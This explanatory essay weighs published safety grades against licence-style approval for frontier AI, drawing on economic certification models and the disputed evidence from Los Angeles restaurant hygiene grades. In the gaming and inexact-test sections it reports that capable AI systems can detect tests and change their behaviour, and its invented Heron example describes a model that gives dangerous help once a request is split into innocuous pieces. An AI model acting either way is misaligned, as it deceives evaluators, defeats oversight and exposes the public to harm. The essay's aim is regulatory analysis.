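# Tiered grades versus binary approval in regulating frontier AI systems

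## Grades, approvals and the question for frontier AI

In safety certification, an outside body such as a government agency, testing laboratory or private rating firm judges whether a product is safe, or how safe it is. Some certifiers only approve or reject a product, as a drug agency does with a new medicine. Others publish a grade, as health inspectors do in cities where restaurants display a letter in the window. The form of the judgement changes what a producer stands to gain by making its product safer.

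In AI, the question concerns frontier systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time and the products built on them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) counts a model as frontier if it could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) instead defines the frontier by performance and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art.

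At the end of 2026, the choice between grades and approval is still under debate. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three bills under discussion in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and that one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, are among those who want graded certification in addition to the law.

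### Four designs

Binary approval is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a licence, that settles whether anyone may sell or use a product. Prescription medicines are the everyday example. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define it more precisely as "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may sell it. Their definition covers only systems with both testing and a veto, so it excludes rules that only make firms test and report, and licences granted without testing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds aircraft and nuclear plants to medicines as models that AI law might copy.

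An approval can come with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a developer can often release a model with added safeguards, rather than releasing it freely or not at all. The decision is still binary in the sense used here, because the regulator either allows the model to go on sale in that form or does not.

A tiered grade is a published rating with three or more ordered levels, like the restaurant's letter grade. A grade alone keeps nothing off the market. A restaurant with a C can stay open, and the grade has an effect only if diners react to it, or the owner does out of pride.

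A minimum standard is a level of quality that a product must meet to be sold legally. A toaster that shocks its owner fails the standard. Binary approval is one strict way to enforce a minimum standard, because the product cannot be sold until the regulator has decided. But an agency does not have to examine each toaster model in advance. The maker can instead declare that the toaster meets the standard, and an inspector may step in only if it turns out not to.

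The last design, minimum plus grades, adds a graded scale above the minimum. A new car has to meet legal crash requirements before a dealer can sell it, and a testing programme then awards it up to five stars.

### Safety grades, hazard levels and assurance levels

AI policy is full of numbered levels, and they measure different things. Three kinds need keeping apart.

A safety grade indicates how safe a product is with its safeguards in place. The closest existing example in AI is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which reviewers grade AI companies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grades for the documents in which companies explain how they will manage dangerous capabilities. Neither quite grades a model the way a crash rating grades a car.

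A hazard level ranks a system by how dangerous it could be and determines which safeguards its developer must apply. Laboratory biosafety levels are an example, with tighter containment required for deadlier pathogens. The EU AI Act uses hazard levels in its risk classes and in its rule that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations) is presumed to pose a systemic risk unless shown otherwise. The capability thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written for themselves are hazard levels too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes them as triggering stronger security and deployment controls when a model crosses one. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy outline, would replace these thresholds with a common government scale covering weapons of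 mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level.

An assurance level indicates how thoroughly someone examined a system. Computer security has had such a scale since 1999, when the Common Criteria, an international standard, introduced levels from 1 to 7. A higher level requires deeper documentation, analysis and testing, but does not measure how secure the product is. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors typically spend a few weeks examining one system through its programming interface and take much of what the company tells them on trust. The highest requires continuous verification meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

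A model's hazard level, safety grade and assurance level can diverge widely, as an invented model called Heron shows. Heron has enough virology knowledge to help an amateur build a pathogen, so its hazard level is 4 out of 4. At launch, an outside team tests it for three weeks, finds that it refuses every dangerous request they try, and gives it a safety grade of A at assurance level 1. Two years later, a second team with full access to the model, the training records and the staff finds that it complies when a user splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. Heron now has a D at assurance level 3, and its hazard level is still 4. The model hasn't changed, but people know more about it, so its maker could truthfully advertise that Heron has gone up two levels even though its safety grade has fallen from A to D.

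The dispute over whether to use grades or binary approval is about safety grades. Hazard levels can determine beforehand which systems need approval at all. Once a system has an approval or a grade, assurance levels determine how much confidence that result justifies.

### How certification fails, and what the failure looks like in data

Grade inflation is a rise in grades without a matching rise in the quality they stand for. A rating firm may grade generously to keep its customers, or an inspector may dislike giving bad news. Inflation is likely when a growing share of products earns top grades while an independent measure of harm, such as injuries, food poisonings or loan defaults, stays flat. The independent measure is essential because the top grades also fill up when products really improve, as when refrigerators use less electricity every year. In that case, the scale no longer separates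 good products from better ones, and the remedy is rescaling, which means raising the cut-offs so that the top grades are hard to reach again.

Rating shopping, in which a producer asks several certifiers for a grade and uses the most favourable, is one way grades can become inflated. An analyst can detect it by comparing the grades producers publish with those they withhold, where those can be found. Brundage and colleagues expect this in AI auditing and recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor.

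Gaming means raising a measured score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. A school does this when it drills its pupils on last year's exam, and AI developers can do something similar. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that a benchmark on a fixed set of questions "can be overfit or gamed". The usual check is a new test that the producer has not seen. If scores drop sharply on it, the old scores were partly due to preparation for the old test. However, Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable AI systems are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour. A model that does so could earn a misleading score even if its developer did not intend to cheat.

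Another sign of gaming is bunching, where an unusually large number of products fall just on the better side of a cut-off. Suppose a scheme scores products from 0 to 100 and awards an A for 90 or above. The table gives invented counts for the score bands around 90.

| Score | Products expected on a smooth curve | Products actually counted |
|---|---|---|
| 80–81 | 52 | 52 |
| 82–83 | 54 | 53 |
| 84–85 | 55 | 49 |
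| 86–87 | 54 | 38 |
| 88–89 | 52 | 21 |
| **90–91 (A begins)** | 49 | 101 |
| 92–93 | 45 | 46 |
| 94–95 | 40 | 41 |

The band just below the cut-off has 31 products fewer than it should, and the band just above has 52 too many. Over the whole table, 54 products have left the B range and 54 extra ones have turned up in the A range. (In real data nobody can observe the middle column. Analysts estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the scores well away from the line.)

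Bunching shows that somebody cares about the cut-off, but not that anybody cheated. The makers of those 54 products may have spent a little more and earned their extra points honestly, as the grade was meant to encourage. They may instead have tuned the product to the test, or the inspector may have raised an 89 to a 90. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst can have a different inspector score the same products again, or follow the products in use. If products at 90 and 91 cause as much harm as products at 87, the bunching does not reflect better quality. With hazard levels, the bunching would form just below the cut-off, because a lower level is better. For example, a developer that wants to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties has a reason to stop training just short of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

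The remaining risk is that buyers ignore the grade. Even an honest, accurate grade does not improve safety through the market if customers would have made the same choices without it. Comparing products just above and below a grade cut-off can again test this. If the cut-off is 90, a product scoring 90 is barely better than one scoring 89, so if it sells much more, the letter is probably the reason. If the two sell equally well, buyers are ignoring the grade. Producers can respond to a grade even when customers do not, out of embarrassment or because an insurer asks, so a careful study measures safety as well as sales.

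Part of the difficulty for AI buyers is that they cannot judge what they are buying. Papakonstantinou and colleagues draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones discount them all, so the seller of a good car earns no premium. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% thought that a firm that takes responsible AI seriously will probably do better financially, but only 27% said they had in-house expertise on the subject. The sample is small and investors are not customers, but the survey suggests that goodwill towards safety is more common than the ability to recognise it. A trustworthy grade could in principle fill that gap.

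Binary approval has some of the same problems. Firms can game the required tests, and an agency under pressure can lower its bar until nearly everything passes, which is a form of grade inflation. Products may bunch at any of the six cut-offs on a seven-letter scale, while approval has only one cut-off, though that one matters far more to a firm. Approval clearly works better when buyers are indifferent, because they cannot choose an unsafe product if nobody may sell it.

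### The case for grades and the case for approval

Those who favour grades argue that a scale rewards improvement at every level, while approval rewards it only up to the line. Suppose approval requires 60 points, while a grading scheme with no minimum awards a C from 60, a B from 75 and an A from 90. A developer at 72 gains nothing under the approval regime by getting safer, but three more points would earn it a B under the grading scheme. Papakonstantinou and colleagues already see this problem in AI governance, where companies aim for compliance and stop there, so the legal minimum risks becoming the most they do. They point to LEED, a rating system for green buildings with four levels of certification, which they say gives builders a reason to go further. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* likewise suggests that public grades could lead to a race to the top if people regard them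 as legitimate.

"At every level" is too strong, since a developer that scores 92 has no more to gain from the letter grades than from the licence. For AI, the argument also rests on analogy, because neither paper measures how developers respond to grades. The upper tiers that Papakonstantinou and colleagues have in mind require evidence that a system does good, which is different from being safe.

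Under the approval regime, a developer that scores 50 needs ten more points before it can sell at all, which is about as strong an incentive as a regulator can create. With grades alone, it can start selling immediately with a D. The main argument for approval is that grades invite inflation and leave unsafe products on sale, while a veto keeps them off the market. This argument is especially strong when the harm falls on outsiders. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C grade bears the risk personally, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack had no say in which model the attacker used. Anderljung and colleagues judged that voluntary certification would probably be insufficient without government intervention. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked for mandatory government-set standards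 and compulsory independent audits.

Carpenter and Ezell add a reason to think that approval's incentives extend somewhat beyond the threshold. The regulator usually wants more proof than the firm would have wanted for itself, so the firm tests more. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, and a company that will apply again next year has reason to keep the agency's goodwill. Frontier developers also depend heavily on their next model, so the same pressure might work on them.

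The two authors are nonetheless doubtful about applying the drug model to AI. Drug regulators deal with an identifiable molecule and with side effects whose probability they can estimate. With frontier AI, it is hard to say exactly what the regulated product is, and some of the harms are too poorly understood to estimate their probability. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major framework for regulating AI by risk defines acceptable risk in numbers. Setting a pass mark requires such a number, or at least a judgement in its place. A graded scale has the same problem, because it requires the same measurements and several thresholds instead of one.

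Combining a minimum standard with grades seems to provide both incentives, since the threat of refusal gives the developer scoring 50 a reason to improve and the letter grades do the same for the developer scoring 72. Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour a version in which the law sets the minimum and independent certification covers higher standards. How well this works depends a good deal on where the regulator sets the minimum. If it is so low that every developer meets it, the system is effectively a grading scheme with extra paperwork, and buyers may treat a model's legal availability as sufficient assurance.

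## What economic models say about pass/fail and finer grades

Economists have used small mathematical models to study where to set the minimum standard and how much to publish about products above it. Most of the models concern students or manufacturers. Each leaves out nearly everything about a real market to isolate one effect, so the numbers below illustrate mechanisms and are not forecasts. "Pass/fail" in these models is also usually milder than binary approval, because a product that fails can often still be sold without a certificate, and its maker loses only the buyers' good opinion.

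### Why coarse grades can tell buyers more

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public can do so better with coarse grades than with exact scores, such as 73 out of 100, if firms can choose not to be certified.

In the simplest example, a product's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Each firm knows its own quality, but buyers do not. Applying for a certificate takes every firm the same amount of time and trouble, *c*. Buyers value a product at the average quality of all products with the same label, and they treat "no label" as a label too. The certifier wants buyers' estimates to be as accurate as possible, so the loss is the average squared gap between those estimates and true quality. With no certification, buyers guess 0.5 for every product and the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

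Under exact grading, a firm of quality *x* gets *x* − *c* if it applies. If it is the best of the firms that stay out, buyers value it at *x*/2, the average of everything from 0 to *x*. These payoffs are equal at *x* = 2*c*, so only firms above 2*c* apply. Buyers value those firms correctly and guess *c* for the rest, which gives a loss of (2/3)*c*³.

With a pass/fail test at cut-off *p*, buyers value passing products at (1 + *p*)/2 and the others at *p*/2. The difference is always 1/2, so firms good enough to pass will apply as long as *c* is no more than 1/2. The certifier can therefore put the cut-off in the middle, where it is most informative, and the loss is 1/48.

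Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honours" scheme, which gives middling firms a plain pass and publishes exact scores for the top firms. If exact scores start at *h*, a plain pass raises a firm's value by *h*/2, which just covers the cost *c* when *h* = 2*c*. The best pass mark is then *c*, halfway to *h*, and the loss is (1/6)*c*³, a quarter of the loss under exact grading.

| Scheme | Loss | Firms certified at *c* = 0.2 | Loss at *c* = 0.2 | Firms certified at *c* = 0.4 | Loss at *c* = 0.4 |
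|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | (2/3)*c*³ | 60% | 0.0053 | 20% | 0.0427 |
| Pass/fail | 1/48 | 50% | 0.0208 | 50% | 0.0208 |
| Pass, with exact scores at the top | (1/6)*c*³ | 80% | 0.0013 | 60% | 0.0107 |

At a cost of 0.2, exact grades leave buyers much better informed than pass/fail does. At 0.4, pass/fail leaves them better informed, because only the top fifth of firms still want an exact grade. The switch comes at a cost of about 0.315.

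For example, consider a firm of quality 0.6 when certification costs 0.4. With an exact grade, it would be left with 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it stayed out, buyers couldn't distinguish it from other uncertified firms, whose quality ranges from 0 to 0.8, and it would get 0.4. Under pass/fail, buyers assume that a passing firm has quality 0.75, so the firm gets 0.35 by applying and 0.25 by staying out. It therefore applies, because the label groups it with better firms. Buyers lose some detail about the best products, but they can now tell the middling ones from the bad.

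The result does not depend on the uniform distribution. Harbaugh and Rasmusen proved that when applying has a cost, exact grading for every applicant is never the most informative scheme, and the best is always either pass/fail or honours. Several letter grades can be best if buyers already have different expectations of different firms. For example, a builder with a poor reputation would welcome a silver rating for a green building, but the rating might not be worth the cost to a builder with an excellent reputation.

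All of this depends on firms being free to refuse measurement. If the law requires every firm to be measured, the certifier doesn't need to attract firms, and exact grades reduce the loss to zero. Existing labels fit this prediction. Among 174 voluntary labels from OECD countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five with exact grades or more than a few levels. The rest were coarser; Energy Star, for example, is pass/fail. All five compulsory labels in their data had fine or exact grades, though that is a small sample.

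So a government that can compel frontier developers to undergo testing can't use this argument for a coarse scale. The argument does apply to voluntary certification above the legal minimum, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour, but how much it matters there depends on *c*. The fee would presumably be small beside a frontier developer's revenue, but letting outsiders examine unreleased models and training records could cost much more.

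### How much quality each scheme produces

Harbaugh and Rasmusen take quality as given, so their model cannot show whether a scheme makes anyone try harder. In Xiao (2024), *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, firms choose their quality. In his quadratic example, a firm of ability θ pays *q*²/(2θ) to reach quality *q*, so each further improvement costs more than the last, and abler firms pay less for the same quality. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they infer from the rating, and they infer zero quality if a product has no rating.

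If the certifier publishes exact quality, one more unit of quality earns the firm one more unit of revenue and costs *q*/θ, so the firm stops at *q* = θ. If the certifier publishes only a pass, the firm will raise quality to meet the pass mark until the cost equals the revenue, which happens when *q* = *q*²/(2θ), or *q* = 2θ. A pass mark can therefore get up to twice as much quality out of a firm as full disclosure would, but only if the certifier sets it at the right level for that firm.

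In this example, one developer has ability 1, another has ability 3, and quality stands for safety. We assume that a developer indifferent between two choices takes the safer one, which a regulator could ensure by setting the mark slightly lower.

| Scheme | Weaker developer | Stronger developer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pass mark at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum of 2, exact scores above it | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
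| Grades with cut-offs at 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Pass mark at 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Under full disclosure, each developer chooses a quality equal to its ability, which is 1 for the weaker developer and 3 for the stronger. Meeting a pass mark of 2 costs the weaker developer 2²/2 = 2, exactly what buyers will pay, so it raises its quality from 1 to 2 and breaks even. The stronger developer lowers its quality from 3 to 2, because buyers see only the pass and would pay nothing for the extra unit. If exact scores above the minimum are published, buyers will pay for that unit, so the stronger developer returns to 3.

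With cut-offs at 2 and 4, the weaker developer takes the lower grade, since reaching 4 would cost it 8 and earn it only 4. The stronger one keeps 1.33 whether it stops at 2 (2 − 4/6) or goes on to 4 (4 − 16/6), so 4 is the highest second cut-off it will reach. With a single pass mark at 6, the stronger developer spends 36/6 = 6 to earn 6 and breaks even. The weaker developer gives up, because it would have to spend 18 to earn the same 6.

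The last two schemes tie because any graded scale involves a trade-off. The lower grade that gets the weaker developer to improve also gives the stronger one an easier option. The stronger developer's profit peaks at a quality of 3 and falls equally on both sides, so it is as well off at 2 as at 4, and at 0 as at 6. Each point the regulator adds to the lower cut-off therefore takes one point off the highest upper cut-off that the stronger developer will accept.

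The better scheme therefore depends on the share of developers that are strong. If seven in ten are strong, the pass mark at 6 gives an average of 4.2 and the two grades give 3.4. If three in ten are strong, the pass mark gives 1.8 and the two grades give 2.6.

Xiao's general results follow the same pattern when abilities vary continuously, the regulator wants the highest average quality, and its ratings involve no randomness. Pass/fail is best if the number of firms rises with ability. If most firms cluster around a middle level, the best scheme sets a minimum and gives exact scores above it. If most firms are weak, the minimum should be low enough for all of them to meet. If firms form two separate clusters, as in the example, a scale of high pass, low pass and fail can be best.

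A small change to full disclosure shows why. Suppose the certifier stops distinguishing scores between 2.9 and 3.1 and counts them all as 2.9. Firms with abilities from 2.9 to 3 lower their quality to 2.9, and those from 3 to 3.1 raise theirs to 3.1. The losses and gains are the same size per firm, so average quality rises only if more firms lie just above 3 than just below it.

Pass/fail is also best if firms are similar enough, which in the quadratic case means that the most able firm is no more than twice as able as the least able. The highest pass mark the least able firm can reach is then at least as high as any quality the most able would choose under full disclosure, so exact scores above it would go unused. Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal quality certification*, had earlier found that under standard assumptions the optimal rule is either pass/fail or a minimum standard with scores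 disclosed above it. There too, pass/fail is optimal only if firms differ little.

For frontier AI, ability would mean how little it costs a developer to make its system safer, and none of these papers measures that. If the few leading companies are about equally able, a single demanding pass mark does better in the models. A regulator whose rules also cover much weaker developers has more reason to grade. However, the averages count an excluded developer as a quality of zero, as if its absence were as bad as a worthless product. A regulator worried about dangerous systems might be content with that absence, since under an enforced pass mark of 6 every system on sale has a quality of 6.

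The low pass mark led the stronger developer to drop from 3 to 2. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, call this letting able firms "coast on their talent". They ask whether a certifier should test results, such as product quality, or the effort that went into them. An effort test stops the coasting but is fragile, because if buyers suspect that the certificate guarantees nothing about the product, they pay nothing for it and no firm has a reason to invest. Under the most robust pass/fail test in their model, a firm passes by clearing a high bar for results, or by clearing a lower bar and proving a set amount of effort. An AI version might let a developer with middling test scores pass if it also documented a certain amount of safety work.

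### How many grades are enough

A scale with only a few grades can preserve most of the revenue that ideal disclosure would bring. Agrawal, Feng and Tang (2026), in *Simple and Robust Quality Disclosure*, calculate how much revenue a seller can lose, in the worst possible market, when a platform publishes tiers instead of using the ideal disclosure rule for that market. Five tiers based on rank, such as "top 10%", guarantee at least 91.71% of the ideal rule's revenue if the platform chooses the boundaries well, with narrower tiers near the top. Five equal tiers of 20% each guarantee about 83%.

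Tiers with fixed quality cut-offs can guarantee only half of the possible revenue, however many tiers there are. For any set of cut-offs, there is some market where all the quality differences that matter fall within a single tier. If every refrigerator scores between 85 and 95, cut-offs at 20, 40, 60 and 80 put them all in the top grade. Tiers based on rank adjust automatically to the products in the market. They would also prevent grade inflation, since only a tenth of products can be in the top tenth. But they suit frontier AI badly because there are so few developers and because ranks don't reflect shared improvement. With five developers, a 20% tier contains one company, and if all five became twice as safe, no grade would change. The calculation also concerns revenue from products whose quality is already fixed, so it is weak evidence about incentives to improve.

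Each extra grade also has a cost, because firms spend money to be on the better side of the line. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Labels*, studies the extreme case in which that spending earns the label but does not improve quality. The cost of a dividing line is the value of the better label multiplied by what he calls mimicry pressure, which reflects how much firms must spend so that those below the line do not imitate them. Lines near the bottom are expensive because every firm above them has to spend money to set itself apart, while the pressure falls to zero near the top.

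Whitmeyer concludes that certifying everyone exactly is wasteful, and that under mild conditions, merging a small group at the bottom under a free default label always improves on it. Under stronger conditions, the best scheme is a single merged group at the bottom with exact certificates above. Xiao finds that a similar scheme is best for middling distributions of ability, although in his model the effort is useful. These results give some reason to take "minimum plus grades" seriously, whether developers respond to grades with real safety work or with gaming.

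### Rejected applicants and easier certifiers

The models so far have had one certifier. Where there are several, a rejected applicant can try an easier one, as researchers do when a leading journal turns down their paper. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, model this with a top-tier certifier that passes only high-quality products and a second-tier certifier that passes anything acceptable. Neither reveals whom it has rejected. Sellers do not know the quality of their own products. They can apply directly to the second tier, or apply to the top tier first and, if rejected, move to the second after a delay.

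In a made-up example, half the products are worth 100 to buyers and half are worth 40, and the delay after a rejection costs a seller a tenth of the price. If every seller applied directly to the second tier, buyers would pay the average value, 70, for a product with its certificate. A single seller could then do better by trying the top tier first, because it would get 100 half the time and 63 otherwise, an average of 81.5. Every seller therefore tries the top tier first, so only rejected products get the second-tier certificate, and buyers pay 40 for them. Sellers now average 68 after the delay, less than the 70 they would get if they all applied directly to the second tier. No seller can do better by applying there directly on its own, because buyers would assume the top tier had rejected its product.

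If a regulator publishes the rejections, a seller that goes directly to the second tier has a clean record. Buyers pay it 70, which is better than 68, so all the sellers do the same. The sellers gain, but buyers know less than before because good and mediocre products now carry the same certificate. Farhi and colleagues proved that, in their model, publishing rejections never makes sellers as a group worse off, while buyers may gain or lose. When sellers can also invest in quality, publication leaves quality unchanged or lowers it, because sellers that no longer try for the top certificate gain nothing from being better than acceptable.

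This result challenges the expectation that transparency makes products safer, but it depends on sellers being able to skip the demanding test. If the law required every developer to use the same certifier, developers could not skip its test to avoid having a failure published.

A certifier that issues full grades can also replace the ladder of separate certificates. In the example, sellers would earn an average of 70 under full grades before paying for the finer testing, so they would prefer full grades to the ladder if that testing cost them less than 2 extra. Buyers would learn as much as they do from the ladder, without the delay, and a good product would still earn 60 more than a mediocre one. For AI, this favours a single graded scheme over several competing pass marks of different strictness.

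*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers decide which test to take and whether to disclose the result, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A public planner could improve on that outcome by raising the standard.

### Inexact tests

Most of these models assume that the certifier measures quality exactly, which real certifiers can rarely do. A restaurant's grade depends on what an inspector happens to find that day, and a carmaker can study the crash test in advance.

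*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes a result by Perez-Richet and Skreta in which firms can falsify what goes into a test, so the best pass mark is higher than the quality the regulator requires. If 60 is good enough and every firm can inflate its score by about 5 points, the regulator sets the mark at 65. A firm with a true score of 60 then fails unless it inflates its score too. When AI models can recognise a test, nobody knows how much their scores are inflated, so the regulator cannot simply raise the mark by that amount.

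Buyers may keep using an inaccurate rating. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), a certifier that sets its own fee can prefer noisier ratings. As noise grows, the certifier may earn the most by charging a fee low enough to attract many more firms, so more firms use the rating even as it becomes less informative. Wide adoption of a safety grade would therefore be poor evidence that the grade is accurate.

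### Certifiers with something to sell

Xiao assumes that the certifier cannot be paid to give a better grade. That assumption is least plausible for credit ratings, since the issuer of a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) considers a certifier that could sell a good certificate for a bribe but would lose all its future business if buyers found out. The certifier stays honest only if its future fees are worth more to it than the bribe.

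Less precise certificates can help a certifier remain credible, because they reduce what a producer would pay for a certificate its product doesn't deserve. Suppose half of all products are worth 100 and half are worth nothing. If the certificates reveal exactly which is which, the maker of a worthless product would pay up to 100 for a good certificate. Now suppose the certifier gives good products the top certificate only half the time, at random, and puts everything else in a lower class. A third of the products in the lower class are good, so buyers pay 33 for them, and the top certificate is worth only 67 more. Pollrich and Wagner find that a patient certifier can remain credible with full disclosure, while a less patient one may need this kind of imprecision.

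By the same logic, binary approval is the most tempting target, because all the value of market access depends on one decision. Several grades above a low minimum divide that value into smaller steps. The threat of lost business also works only if buyers eventually discover a product's quality. They soon notice a bad appliance, but a model's weak safeguards might go unnoticed until somebody exploits them, which could take years.

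### Buyers who do not pay for safety

Xiao's model assumes that buyers pay for every unit of quality they can infer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) partly supports that assumption for AI. In its model, businesses that build on a language model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay higher access fees for a safer one. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, and competition among the businesses generally increases that investment. But this result is also theoretical, and the businesses pay only to avoid costs they bear themselves, not to prevent harm to others.

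Evidence from eBay suggests that the effect of a stricter certification threshold depends on the market. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Raising the Bar* (2023) found that consumers there gained from a stricter threshold largely in markets with more complaints. If complaints are a sign that buyers care about quality, a stricter threshold helps most in markets where buyers care more about it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that in other sectors, the surrounding market and policy conditions made labels effective.

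The law can supply that force directly. If buyers ignore safety altogether, the two developers both choose a quality of 0 under any system of grades, because no grade earns them anything. But if a regulator bans every system below 3, and permission to sell is worth 6 to each developer, both comply, because reaching 3 costs the weaker developer 4.5 and the stronger one 1.5. The weaker developer would meet a minimum of up to nearly 3.5, and the stronger one a minimum of up to 6. Grades above the minimum would add nothing unless someone other than the buyers, such as an insurer, gave developers a financial reason to earn them.

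## Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, San Diego and New York

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade for hygiene, and inspectors issued the first cards in January 1998. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, notes that San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947 and that, by one estimate, about 400 American cities did so in 1951. But Los Angeles became the standard example of a simple public grade that makes a product safer, and economists have studied it more closely than any other such grading scheme.

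### From an inspection score to a letter

A Los Angeles restaurant starts each unannounced inspection with 100 points and loses some for every violation. Under the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Reference Guide for the Food Official Inspection Report*, inspectors deduct four points for a major violation, such as a cook preparing raw chicken and then touching ready-to-eat food without washing their hands. They deduct two points for a minor violation, such as washing hands for less than ten seconds, and one for a low-risk lapse. The final score determines the grade posted in the restaurant's window.

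| Score | What the restaurant displays |
|---|---|
| 90–100 | A |
| 80–89 | B |
| 70–79 | C |
| Below 70 | The score itself |

Los Angeles County also has a minimum standard beneath the letter grades. When the grading scheme began, the county closed any restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation, according to Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. That minimum was older than the letters. The Los Angeles Times' *Restaurant Watch* reported in 1997 that inspectors had closed about one in 50 of the restaurants they inspected over two years. Before the letters, a restaurant that stayed above the minimum had little to worry about because, according to the magazine *Choices*, violations carried no fines and restaurants did not have to show customers their scores.

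The events of January 1998 therefore come close to a test of what grades add to an existing minimum, but the county began to enforce that minimum more strictly at about the same time. It shut more than 280 restaurants and cafeterias in December 1997, and the Los Angeles Times' *Open--and Making the Grade* quoted owners who complained that inspectors were closing restaurants for any offence they could find.

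### The dispute over illness

Jin and Leslie (2003) looked for effects on scores, sales and illness. After allowing for changes in the scoring rules, they found that compulsory grade cards raised the average score by 4.4 points. Jin and Leslie recognised that inspectors might only have become more lenient once a letter was at stake, so they turned to hospital records, which inspectors could not influence.

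Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, before and after Los Angeles introduced hygiene grade cards. They also compared them with admissions for other digestive disorders, to account for changes in hospital use unrelated to food. Foodborne admissions in Los Angeles fell by about 20% relative to these comparisons. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants themselves had become cleaner.

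This finding was very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after its publication. Officials or commentators cited it in support in 61% of the local debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

Ho and colleagues initially believed the finding but came to doubt it while planning a trial of grades in Seattle. They reproduced the 20% result, then extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added cases of illness that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the mid-1990s. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch appear to have been the main cause. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with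 the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| **1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades)** | 16.1 | 12.0 |
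| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Salmonella was already declining in Los Angeles and Orange counties before 1998, and that year it fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues then repeated Jin and Leslie's calculation as if the other nine Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998, though seven had no grades at the time and San Diego and Riverside had used them for decades. The calculation still produced an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

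Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the statistical model. It assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but foodborne admissions were falling while the others rose. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of grades was zero.

In a reply published alongside the critique, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California, but maintained that it was pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties, for example if restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. But Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. Spillovers also cannot explain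 why salmonella was falling in Orange County in 1996 and 1997, before Los Angeles had any grades. The safety measures that egg producers adopted after the outbreak are a more likely cause.

There is now little reason to believe the 20% figure. Grades may still have had a smaller effect that cannot be detected in the data, because hospital admissions for foodborne illness are rare and erratic. The estimate from the 1995 to 1999 records is zero, but its margin of error includes a fall of up to about 18%.

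The findings on scores and customer demand still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them, but the higher scores are harder to interpret without the hospital result. That result was the main reason to think that kitchens had changed rather than inspectors. The same difficulty arose in 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspection Grades Up for Eateries in County* reported that the county's director of public health said the grades had made food safer, but the only evidence offered was that restaurants were getting higher grades.

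### San Diego: almost everyone gets an A

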